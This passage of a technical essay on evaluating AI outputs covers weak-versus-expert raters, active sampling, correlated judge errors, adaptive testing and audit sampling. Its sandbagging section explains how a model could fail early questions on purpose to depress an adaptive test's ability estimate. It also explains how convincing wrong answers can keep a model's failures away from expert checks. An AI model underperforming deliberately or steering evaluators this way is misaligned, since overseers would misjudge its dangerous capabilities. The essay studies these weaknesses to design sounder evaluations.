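where *G* is the weak rater's verdict, *H* is the expert's, *N* is the number of outputs the weak rater scores and *n* is the number the expert scores too. The first term is small when weak verdicts are plentiful. The second depends on how much the gap between the raters varies from one output to the next. If the weak rater in the example accepted 12 outputs that the expert rejected, and rejected 2 that the expert accepted, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. The expert's 200 verdicts alone would give 2.1. So a weak rater that agrees with the expert 93% of the time is worth only about 60 extra expert verdicts here.

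### How often to ask the expert

Angelopoulos and colleagues also account for the price of each verdict. The weak rater gives every item a score *G*, and with probability π the evaluator also asks the expert for a score *H*. An item contributes *G* to the average if the expert doesn't see it, and *G* + (*H* − *G*)/π if the expert does. This again uses inverse-probability weighting, but applies it to the correction *H* − *G* instead of the verdict.

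The simplest policy uses the same probability *p* for every item. Let *V* be the variance of the expert's verdicts, *e* the average squared difference between the two raters, and *r* the price of a weak verdict as a fraction of an expert one. The rate that gives the smallest error for a given budget is

*p* = √(*r* × *e* / (*V* − *e*))

If *e* is as large as *V*/(1 + *r*), the formula no longer applies, and the evaluator should skip the weak rater and send everything to the expert.

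If the expert accepts half the items, the variance *V* is 0.25, and the expert alone would need 625 verdicts to reach a standard error of two percentage points. Suppose a weak verdict costs a hundredth as much as an expert one. If *e* is 0.10, the expert should see about 8% of items. The weak rater then scores 3,437 items and the expert checks 281 of them, for a total cost equal to 315 expert verdicts, about half the cost of using the expert alone. If *e* is 0.20, the expert should see 20% of items, and the total cost equals 551 expert verdicts, a saving of only 12%.

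With right-or-wrong verdicts, *e* is the share of items on which the raters disagree, so a weak rater that agrees with the expert on 80% of items is barely worth using. It is more useful if it reports probabilities. If it is wrong on 20% of items, equally often in each direction, and reports 80% or 20% instead of yes or no, *e* falls from 0.20 to 0.16 and the saving rises to 26%. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate the weak rater's scores before using them.

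The weak rater must be far more accurate to save money when failures are rare. In the earlier pool with 100 errors among 10,000 outputs, *V* is only 0.0099. The checker that misses half the errors and accepts every correct output has an *e* of 0.005, and at the same prices it would save 39%. But if it also rejected 1% of the correct outputs, *e* would rise to about 0.015, which is more than *V*, and under the rule the expert would check everything. Recalibrating the checker's scores would restore a saving of about 9%.

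### Asking more often where the weak rater is likely to be wrong

The second policy varies the rate from item to item. If *u*(*x*) is the expected squared difference between the raters on item *x*, the best rate is

π(*x*) = γ√*u*(*x*), or 1 if *u*(*x*) is above a threshold

The evaluator finds the threshold and the constant γ by numerical search. Below the threshold, the rule is related to Neyman allocation. If *u* is the same for every item, the rule again gives the fixed rate. Zrnic and Candès introduced the general approach as active statistical inference, for a fixed number of expert labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also optimize that number. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several cheap raters that differ in price and accuracy.

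Suppose the weak rater's average error is still 0.10, but it is wrong on 2% of the items in one half of the pool and 18% in the other. The best policy then sends about 4% of the easy half and 11% of the hard half to the expert, and the saving rises from 50% to 59%. If the weak rater mistakes the hard half for the easy one, the saving falls to 10%. As with a poor surrogate, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased.

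Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on Chatbot Arena, a collection of head-to-head comparisons between chatbots, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. The weak rater was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the strong rater was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. They set the policy using comparisons between other models. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the varying policy needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater needed alone. They repeated the test on only the quarter of comparisons the weak rater was surest about and the quarter it was least sure about. In this test, the varying policy needed about 50% of the strong rater's budget, and its advantage over the fixed rate was larger. Because the strong rater was itself a model, these savings are for estimating Gemini's verdicts, which may differ from a careful person's.

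Attributed question answering (AQA) is a harder test, in which human raters judge whether a system's answer is correct and supported by the document it cites. The researchers had no related data to set the policy, so they sent the first 200 items to the human raters. The fixed-rate and varying-rate policies both then beat human verdicts alone, but varying the rate was little better than fixing it.

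An oracle policy, which uses the actual difference between the raters on each item, often did considerably better. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak rater's poor estimates of its own uncertainty. They computed *u* as *g*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the probability the weak rater gives to a positive verdict. An item with *g* = 99% goes to the expert about a fifth as often as one with *g* = 50%, whether or not the weak rater's confidence is justified. Their analysis of the error shows that the main danger is overconfidence on items where the weak rater is badly wrong. Part of the gap will always remain, because the actual difference on an item is unknown until the expert rates it.

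### A limit of two

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the weak rater is no more accurate than the target model, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. This limit holds however many outputs the weak rater judges, as long as the evaluator picks the items for the expert at random.

Let ρ be the correlation between the weak rater's verdicts and the expert's. The proof first shows that, with right-or-wrong verdicts, the best unbiased method is a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which makes each expert label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. It then shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the weak rater agrees with the expert at least half the time but no more often than the target is right.

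To see where the limit comes from, suppose the target is right 90% of the time and the weak rater's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the weak rater's only mistakes are rejecting correct answers. It then rejects 20% of the answers, half of which are wrong. Before the weak rater's verdict, the variance of the expert's verdict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Afterwards, only the rejected answers are uncertain, and the average variance falls to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. An expert label is therefore worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 expert labels without the weak rater. If the weak rater instead misses half the wrong answers and rejects an equal number of correct ones, an expert label is worth only 1.25.

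On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time as weak raters for each other and for weaker models. The gain stayed below two, and often far below, except when the model being judged was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the gain with GPT-4 as the weak rater came close to two for some models but never reached it. Gains were higher when the rater gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. With probabilities, the gain from using Llama 3.1 405B as the rater was still below two for the stronger Claude 3.5, but slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the rater.

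A weak rater that makes fewer mistakes than the target can save more expert labels. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the target, with ε below 1, it can cut expert labels by a factor of at most 2/ε. To cut them to a tenth, it would have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the target. That is plausible where checking is much easier than doing the task, as when a program can test the target's code, but not when last year's model grades this year's on questions that are hard for both.

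High agreement with the expert doesn't guarantee any saving. If 99% of a model's outputs are correct, a rater that accepts everything agrees with the expert 99% of the time and provides no information.

Without expert labels, a weak rater can rank better models below worse ones. Suppose a weak rater gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and two target models answer all of those correctly plus some of the others, scoring 85% and 90%. The weak rater marks each extra correct answer as a mistake. It agrees with the first model on 95% of the questions and with the second on only 90%, so the better model gets the lower score. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but when Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, judge the top ten models on that test, the ranking was badly out of order. When the target is right on every question the weak rater gets right,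 correcting the weak rater's verdicts can save at most 11% of the expert labels.

The limit applies only to unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias in return for less noise. They jointly estimate the target's failure rate, the share of failures that the weak rater flags, and the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. They keep the last two within ranges calculated from the expert-labelled outputs. For example, if an expert has found 20 failures and the weak rater flagged 15 of them, the estimated share of failures flagged must lie between about 62% and 83%. These are 75% intervals, so the true value will quite often fall outside them, which biases the estimate. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the alternatives, and up to about 30% lower when they made separate estimates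 for groups of outputs with similar weak-rater confidence. The gains were largest when expert labels were scarcest.

### What better selection would need to know

The factor-two limit also assumes that the expert sees a random sample. Selecting items for the expert can beat that limit, sometimes by a lot. In the best case above, the weak rater rejects every wrong answer, so an evaluator who knew this could send only rejected answers to the expert. The uncertainty would then come only from the rejected fifth of the pool, and each expert label would be worth nine random ones instead of 1.8.

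The gain depends heavily on how many wrong answers the weak rater accepts. In each row of the table, the target and the weak rater are each right 90% of the time, but the kinds of mistakes the weak rater makes vary by row. The last column uses Neyman's rule to divide the expert's labels between accepted and rejected answers.

| Wrong answers the weak rater accepts | Value of an expert label, random selection | Value of an expert label, best division |
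|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| One in ten | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Half | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the weak rater accepts one in ten wrong answers, the gain from selection falls by more than two thirds, and half of the expert's labels have to go to accepted answers. An evaluator who plans for one in ten when the weak rater accepts half of them does no better than with expert labels alone. An evaluator who assumes the weak rater accepts no wrong answers will never check the accepted ones, so the estimate will be biased and the evaluator won't be able to detect the bias from the data.

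The evaluator needs to know how often the weak rater's confident acceptances are wrong, which is hard to learn with a small budget. Dividing the pool by subject doesn't solve this problem. Dorner and colleagues calculated the gain for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and it was below two in every one when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from each use of a weak rater's scores separately. They replayed human evaluations from three collections of preference judgments and from 19 AQA systems, revealing only the verdicts that each method requested. Most of the benefit came from stratified sampling, which here meant dividing the items into ten groups by score and requesting verdicts from each group in proportion to its size. Without the score groups, squared error was 7–62% higher on the preference data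 and about twice as high for many of the AQA systems. With the groups, even the best linear correction using the scores could reduce squared error by only another 1–5%.

Giving some groups more than their share of labels was riskier. Liu, Zou and colleagues based each group's share on the weak rater's uncertainty. This reduced squared error for 13 of the 19 AQA systems, but the effect ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the weak rater gave nearly perfect scores to the top group of answers, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers. When the researchers made the weak rater's probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests, and when they made them less extreme, it fell in 20.

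### Mistakes that both models make with confidence

A weak rater is most likely to accept a wrong answer with confidence if it would have given the same answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how often two models do this. If *c* is how often they choose the same option, and *c*₀ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would, their similarity is

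κ = (*c* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀)

A value of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models would. In the study, nine models marked other models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Each gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for each marked model's accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the smaller Qwen scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

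Choosing a rater from another company helps, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate.

If the expert sees a random sample, these shared mistakes reduce precision but cause no bias, because the expert's verdicts measure how lenient the weak rater is towards this particular target. The mistakes do more damage when the weak rater's confidence determines what the expert sees. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied a common version of this arrangement called a cascade, in which a cheap rater's verdict stands if the rater is confident and the item otherwise goes to a more expensive rater. The cheap rater was Jev, a model that returns only probabilities. On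 Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven sets of graded ratings, three language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. For a second cheap rater, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

Some of these may be matters of opinion. Where several people had rated an item, most of Jev's confident "errors" were on items that had divided them. The overlap limited how much a cascade could improve accuracy. Cascades that started with Jev and passed its doubtful verdicts to one of these three models were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single rater, even with the confidence threshold chosen in hindsight. But they cut costs by more than half on most of the datasets.

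A second model is a poor substitute for a human expert on outputs where the first model is confidently wrong. A cascade also never checks confident verdicts, so inverse-probability weighting can't correct for the errors it misses.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes counting the contradictions that two models share, as a partial test for shared error that needs no expert labels. If both models agree with a statement and also with its negation, they have made the same mistake about one of the two. The count is only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses any false belief that both models hold without contradicting themselves.

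### Mixing in uniform sampling

The usual protection against misplaced confidence is to let the weak rater influence, but not fully determine, which items the expert checks. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) look for the best mixture of two sets of sampling probabilities, one that follows the weak rater's uncertainty and one that is the same for every item.

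The earlier example with an easy half and a hard half shows why using both raters is attractive. The table gives the saving compared with using the expert alone, both when the weak rater knows which half is hard and when it mistakes the easy half for the hard one.

| How the evaluator selects items for the expert | Saving, halves right | Saving, halves reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every item | 50% | 50% |
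| Rate follows the weak rater's uncertainty | 59% | 10% |
| Average of the two rates | 56% | 37% |

Averaging loses three points when the signal is good but recovers 27 when it is bad. It still does worse than uniform sampling if the signal is reversed, so the evaluator would ideally base the mixture on the signal's quality.

Li and colleagues choose the mixture using an initial batch of expert labels, which counts towards the budget. They use the batch to estimate how large the weak rater's errors are on different kinds of items, and from that calculate which mixture would give the smallest variance. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they choose the mixture that does best in the worst case, assuming the estimates are off by no more than a certain limit. With a small initial batch, the limit is loose and the result is close to uniform sampling. As the batch grows, the rule relies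 more on the weak rater. They prove that the result is no worse than either of the original sampling rules, provided the evaluator can estimate the best mixture accurately. The theory guarantees this only as the number of items grows without bound.

Their tests included a survey about the 2020 US election and three sets of texts that GPT-4o had annotated for qualities such as political bias. On the survey, sampling by estimated error was much noisier than uniform sampling when the initial batch was small, while the mixture was never worse than either. On the texts, sampling by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide error margins, because GPT-4o reported high confidence in answers it got wrong. The mixture was essentially never worse than uniform sampling and was sometimes much better than both other methods.

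Uniform sampling is a fairly weak baseline, though. Liu, Zou and colleagues adapted the method to the AQA systems and found that it beat uniform sampling with the same initial batch for 18 of 19 systems, but beat the simple procedure with ten score groups for only four. For an evaluator with a few hundred expert labels, sampling in proportion within score groups is probably the better starting point, and it doesn't depend on the weak rater's confidence being right.

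In all of these methods, the target model can influence which outputs the expert checks, because the weak rater reads what the target wrote. A target that produces convincing wrong answers moves its failures into the group that the expert seldom sees. This could happen without intent if the target was trained to satisfy a similar rater. The target can't influence the uniform part of the sample, but that part has to be large enough to be informative. Suppose the weak rater confidently accepts 9,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the expert checks 100 of those at random and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the 9,000 could still contain as many as 270 errors.

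## Adaptive tests and test-takers who answer wrongly on purpose

Computerized adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so the test includes few questions whose outcome is nearly certain. Medical and nursing licensing exams use the method, and since 2025 several research groups have adapted it to estimate a language model's ability and rank it against other models.

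An evaluator who uses active testing can select items using a signal that doesn't depend on the target's outputs, but in an adaptive test the target's answers determine which question comes next.

### How much one question reveals

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which places test-takers and questions (items) on a single scale. In its two-parameter model, a test-taker of ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

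*P*(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. Both come from calibration, in which many earlier test-takers answer the items. The ability scale usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The information an item carries about a test-taker is

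*I*(θ) = *a*² × *P*(θ) × (1 − *P*(θ))

An item gives the most information about a test-taker's ability when its difficulty equals that ability. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

An item with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0 provides 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information about a test-taker of ability 0, who has an even chance of answering it correctly. It provides only 0.10 units about a test-taker of ability 2, who gets it right 95% of the time. To estimate ability with a standard error of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 20 such items for the weaker test-taker and about 110 for the stronger one.

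The test runs as a loop:

1. The program starts from a provisional ability estimate, usually 0.
2. It picks the unused item that carries the most information at that estimate.
3. The test-taker answers, and the checker marks the answer.
4. The program re-estimates ability from all the answers so far.
5. It returns to step 2 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Like uncertainty sampling, adaptive testing favours questions that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. It picks them by a fixed rule rather than at random, so weighting can't correct the result. The estimate is reliable only if the questions are calibrated correctly and a single number is enough to describe the test-taker. The checker also has to mark each answer before the next question is chosen, which is easier with an answer key than with a human expert.

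### Short tests for language models

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks on the recorded answers of 102 models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during each one's training. To check whether a short test was valid, they used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were on average.

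| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, percent correct | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

With 100 questions, 6.3 of the 8.2 places gained came from replacing percent correct with an ability estimate, which gives more weight to questions that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Adaptive selection mattered more for stability, cutting the fluctuation between successive points in training by about two thirds compared with random questions scored the same way.

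Adaptive selection also avoided questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Better models are usually no more likely than weaker ones to match a wrong key, so a mislabelled question has low discrimination and provides little information. But in the film-review experiment, active testing magnified the effect of wrong labels.

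*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the standard error was low enough. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, an average of 41 adaptively chosen questions from a bank of 5,600 gave ability estimates closer to the full-bank result than 100 random questions did. The advantage was smaller for estimates of the ordinary percentage score, which were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points with the adaptive questions and 2.4 with the random ones. On TruthfulQA, the average error in that score was slightly larger with 48 adaptive questions (2.3 points) than with 100 random ones (2.1 points).

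Models also rank differently by ability than by percent correct. On the two benchmarks for which Li, Tang and colleagues give figures, 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places. Rankings by ability agreed better between two random halves of the same benchmark than rankings by percent correct did, which suggests the changes aren't just noise. But an evaluator who wants to know how often a model fails still needs the percentage.

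Adaptive tests show the largest savings in questions when they are compared with the full question bank. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 medical questions that over 40,000 medical students had helped to calibrate. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the bank, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank. But in their simulation, an adaptive test needed 58 questions to reach a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 89 for random selection. Adaptive selection therefore saved about a third of the questions, and the rest of the saving came from accepting a less precise estimate than the full bank gives.

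Zheng and colleagues also report that the short tests reproduced the full ranking exactly. This is surprising because several neighbouring models had full-bank abilities within 0.03 of each other, while each short test had a standard error of about 0.3. With errors that large, a fair number of these models would probably swap places.

Summaries, translations and other free text are usually scored on a continuous scale, not marked right or wrong. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such scores and stopped testing a pair of models once their order was clear. With about 2% of the items, the rank correlation with the full evaluation was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. A fixed set of the most discriminating items reached 0.71, so most of the gain didn't require adapting to each model. Adapting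 helped more when the tested models came from families absent from the calibration, with a correlation of 0.76 for the adaptive ranking and 0.63 for the fixed set. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked models from the new families in nearly the reverse order.

Calibration takes a lot of work because earlier models have to answer the whole bank. Balkır and colleagues estimate that it saves as much work as it takes only after about 70 further model evaluations on the same dataset.

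### When the model is stronger than the calibration group

If a new model is better than every model in the calibration group, the program moves quickly to the hardest questions and runs out of suitable ones. Suppose the hardest questions have difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, and the new model has ability 4. Each of those questions then provides only 0.10 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 110 of them, if the bank has that many.

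This happened in the medical test. Its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, but the strongest models had abilities above 2. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 questions, whereas models with abilities near 0 needed 23. This is about what the formula predicts, since a typical question in that bank gives roughly three times as much information about a model of ability 0 as about o1. The same problem occurs in tests of people. In *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing*, a study of a Korean medical exam, students at both ends of the scale reached the 50-question limit because the bank had too few questions at their level.

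Asking more questions can't make up for missing calibration data. If no calibration model answered a question correctly, the data indicate that it is hard but put no upper limit on how hard, so its estimated difficulty depends on the statistical assumptions made before calibration. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such questions receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't distinguish a model that can barely answer them from one that finds them easy. Some of these questions may have a wrong answer key instead of being hard. The protection against mislabelled questions is weakest here, because the calibration data give no evidence about these questions' discrimination.

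To test how well a calibration works on newer models, Li, Tang and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The larger error is still usable, but the later models were not necessarily far stronger than the earlier ones. The reported standard error may not reflect this kind of error, because the program treats the calibrated difficulties as exact. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, note that this makes standard errors too small, and that large calibration errors do the most harm at extreme abilities.

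The remedy is to add newer models to the calibration, and harder questions where the question bank has too few. Someone must write and mark questions at the new model's level, and a weak checker may not be able to.

### Failing first and correcting later

Psychometricians have worried for decades about test-takers who manipulate which questions an adaptive test gives them. In 1993 Howard Wainer warned about adaptive tests that let people change their answers. An examinee could answer every question wrongly on purpose to get easy questions, then correct all the answers at the end. This became known as the Wainer strategy.

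Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, tested the strategy of answering wrongly on purpose and correcting the answers during review, using both simulated and real examinees. The strategy raised some ability estimates and lowered others, depending on the examinee's true ability, how well the examinee carried out the plan, and whether the scoring used maximum likelihood or a Bayesian method. Maximum likelihood picks the ability that best explains the answers, while a Bayesian method also takes into account which abilities are common.

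Other researchers disagree about who benefits. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered an examinee who answers all 30 questions wrongly and then corrects them. They found that strong examinees always lose, because even a perfect score on easy questions doesn't indicate high ability. Weaker examinees could gain at most 0.2 units on the ability scale, and anyone who didn't correct their answers could lose eight or more. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated 10,000 examinees and found instead that strong ones tended to gain and weak ones to lose.

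The treatment of perfect scores probably explains much of this difference. Suppose an examinee of ability 2 gets 30 questions of difficulty −2, all with discrimination 1.5. The examinee has about a 93% chance of answering all of them correctly. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a perfect score, and Cui and colleagues assigned it an ability of 3.5, however easy the questions were. With a single mistake, the estimate would be only about 0.2. A Bayesian method with a standard normal prior on ability would give about 0.7 even for the perfect score. The strategy therefore helps mainly when the scoring rule doesn't account for how easy the questions were.

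Restricting answer changes also works. The simulation scored 30-question tests under several rules, and the table shows the effect of the Wainer strategy, adapted to each rule.

| Rule for changing answers | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No changes, honest examinees | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Any answer, at the end of the test | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| At most five answers, with adjusted scoring | 0.04 | 0.37 |
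| Within two blocks of 15 questions | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Within three blocks of 10 questions | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Within six blocks of 5 questions | 0.00 | 0.23 |

With six blocks, the strategy does almost no damage, because the examinee has to correct each block before the next one begins. Without restrictions, the average bias is small because large gains and losses partly cancel. Vispoel and Hendrickson's *Limiting Answer Review and Change on Computerized Adaptive Vocabulary Tests* found that restricting review had no reliable effect on ability estimates, measurement error or testing time in live tests.

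Blocks don't stop a different trick, the Kingsbury strategy. If the next question seems easier than the last, the examinee infers that the last answer was probably wrong and goes back to change it. In the simulation, this raised scores by about 0.05 under every rule that Cui and colleagues tried. The gain is small, partly because consecutive questions late in the test are similarly difficult.

### Models that aim for a low score

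A program that tests a language model can rule out the Wainer strategy by not letting the model revise its answers. But a model may still have a reason to score low, because the developer may delay its release or restrict its use if a test shows that it has a dangerous capability. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) define sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. They note that the developer, too, may benefit from a result that understates what the model can do.

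Researchers instructed models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now long superseded, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. The models could do so while maintaining their performance on harmless tests. This shows that models can underperform selectively when told to, but it is little evidence of how often a model would do it unprompted. A weak checker makes the problem worse. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes the concern that a model could hand in deliberately poor work that looks adequate in areas where quality is hard to verify, such as AI safety research.

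An adaptive test magnifies the effect of early wrong answers. Suppose a model of ability 2 deliberately fails the first five of 30 questions and then does its best. Every question has discrimination 1.5, and the scoring is Bayesian, as above. The fixed test has questions spread evenly from difficulty −3 to 3 in random order, and the adaptive test always has a question available whose difficulty matches the current estimate. If the honest answers match their expected values, the final estimates are roughly as follows.

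| Test | All questions answered honestly | First five failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The adaptive test is more accurate than the fixed test for an honest model but less accurate for a dishonest one. The five failures lower the adaptive test's estimate by about 1.25 units and the fixed test's by about 0.75. After the failures, the adaptive estimate is about −1.7, so the next questions are very easy. The model answers nearly all of them correctly, but a correct answer to an easy question is weak evidence of high ability. Each answer also moves the estimate less than the one before, from 0.2 units for the sixth question to 0.05 for the last.

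By the end, the adaptive test has included no question with a difficulty above 0.6. The fixed test has 12 questions above that level, and the model would get five or six of them right. The adaptive test misses those answers, which an evaluator looking for a dangerous capability would probably care about most.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found that even a 45-question test can considerably underestimate strong students who make early mistakes, while early lucky guesses by weak students did much less harm. One likely reason is that many tests use a three-parameter model, which allows for guessing but not for careless slips, so a wrong answer to a very easy question counts as strong evidence of low ability, whereas a correct answer to a hard one may be luck. GMAC's *Guess Again* (2011) used data from a live admissions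 test to simulate runs of correct answers, and its results contradict the common belief in the importance of the opening questions. Because it studied correct answers, its results are compatible with Rulison and Loken's finding that early mistakes do more damage.

A checker that wrongly rejects a few early answers would lower the estimate in the same way, even if the model answered honestly. This is another reason to use adaptive tests mainly where marking is reliable.

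Rulison and Loken recommend a four-parameter model:

*P*(θ) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *c* is the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly, and *d*, slightly below 1, allows for slips by a very strong one. Allowing for slips and using a weaker starting assumption about ability reduced the error for strong students who began badly, because their ability estimates recovered faster. This combination also did slightly better than saving the most discriminating questions for later in the test.

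This remedy can help only if the test-taker eventually shows its ability. A model that consistently answers like one of ability 0 would get an estimate near 0 on either kind of test, and its pattern of answers would look normal. The adaptive test makes this easier because it mostly asks questions near difficulty 0, and the model only has to get about half of them right. On a fixed test, the model would also have to get most easy questions right and most hard ones wrong, in believable proportions, which gives it more chances to get the pattern wrong.

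An evaluator can recover some of this protection by adding hard questions that appear regardless of earlier answers. In the example, the final estimate of 0.6 implies an 11% chance of success on a question of difficulty 2. A model of ability 2 that had stopped failing on purpose would have a 50% chance. If it answered three of five such questions correctly, the evaluator would have good reason to doubt the estimate, because a model of ability 0.6 would do that well only about 1% of the time. These questions require little extra testing, but they can't expose a model that fails every hard question.

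*Playing Dumb*, a forum proposal, suggests a check that doesn't depend on difficulty. The evaluator tests the same knowledge twice, once with formal questions that look like a test and once with casual ones, then compares the answers. A model that does worse on the formal questions may be hiding what it knows, but the comparison fails if the model recognises both sets as tests.

Developers could also exploit predictable question selection. Balkır and colleagues warn that they could train a model specifically on the questions the program is likely to choose, and suggest recalibrating the question bank from time to time. In Hofmann and colleagues' procedure, the first question is always the same, and the answers so far determine each later one. Li, Tang and colleagues instead draw each question after the first at random from the five most informative. This keeps any one question from appearing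 in more than 12% of tests, but the model's answers still determine which five questions can be drawn.

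## Sampling in financial audits

Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of errors large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. A large company records far more entries in a year than anyone could trace to an invoice or a bank statement, so auditors examine some and draw a conclusion about the rest. The company, called the auditee, writes the entries and keeps most of the documents behind them. It can also learn what its auditors tend to examine, much as a developer could learn which questions tend to appear in an adaptive test.

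Two standards set out how auditors should sample. ISA 530 is an international standard that national regulators adopt, as Ireland's regulator, IAASA, did in *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022). *AS 2315* is from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Both standards distinguish the risk of checking too few items from the risk of judging them wrongly. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one they would have reached by applying the same test to every item. It falls as the sample grows. Non-sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as choosing an unsuitable test or failing to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has read.

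A sample can make correct accounts look wrong, in which case the auditor usually does more work and discovers the mistake. It can also make wrong accounts look correct, which gives the auditor no reason to keep checking. IAASA treats this second mistake as more serious because it is more likely to lead to the wrong audit opinion.

According to the PCAOB, good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. That is believable when the risk comes from the auditor's carelessness, but much less so when the auditee forges the documents.

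The auditor also has to set a tolerable misstatement, which is the most an account can be wrong by without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk, such as one that could by itself be wrong by the tolerable amount. They can sample from the remaining items, each of which should have a chance of selection.

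An auditor can project errors from a sample onto the pool it came from, but not errors from items picked individually. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who examines every twentieth item in a pool of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatement projects $60,000 for the pool. A $3,000 error in an item picked individually adds only $3,000 to the estimated total. An auditor who examines only the largest items therefore learns nothing directly about the others, just as checking only flagged outputs gives no estimate of the errors in unflagged ones.

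### Giving every dollar the same chance

Monetary-unit sampling treats an account as a pool of dollars instead of a pool of entries. The auditor draws dollars at random and examines the whole entry that each one belongs to, so an entry of $10,000 is a hundred times as likely to come up as an entry of $100. The number of draws is

*n* = *F* × *B* / *T*

where *B* is the recorded total, *T* is the tolerable misstatement and *F* is a confidence factor. For 95% confidence *F* is 3, as in the rule of three. With accounts of $10 million and a tolerable misstatement of $500,000, the auditor draws 3 × 10,000,000 / 500,000 = 60 dollars. If $500,000 of the total is false, all 60 draws miss it only about 5% of the time.

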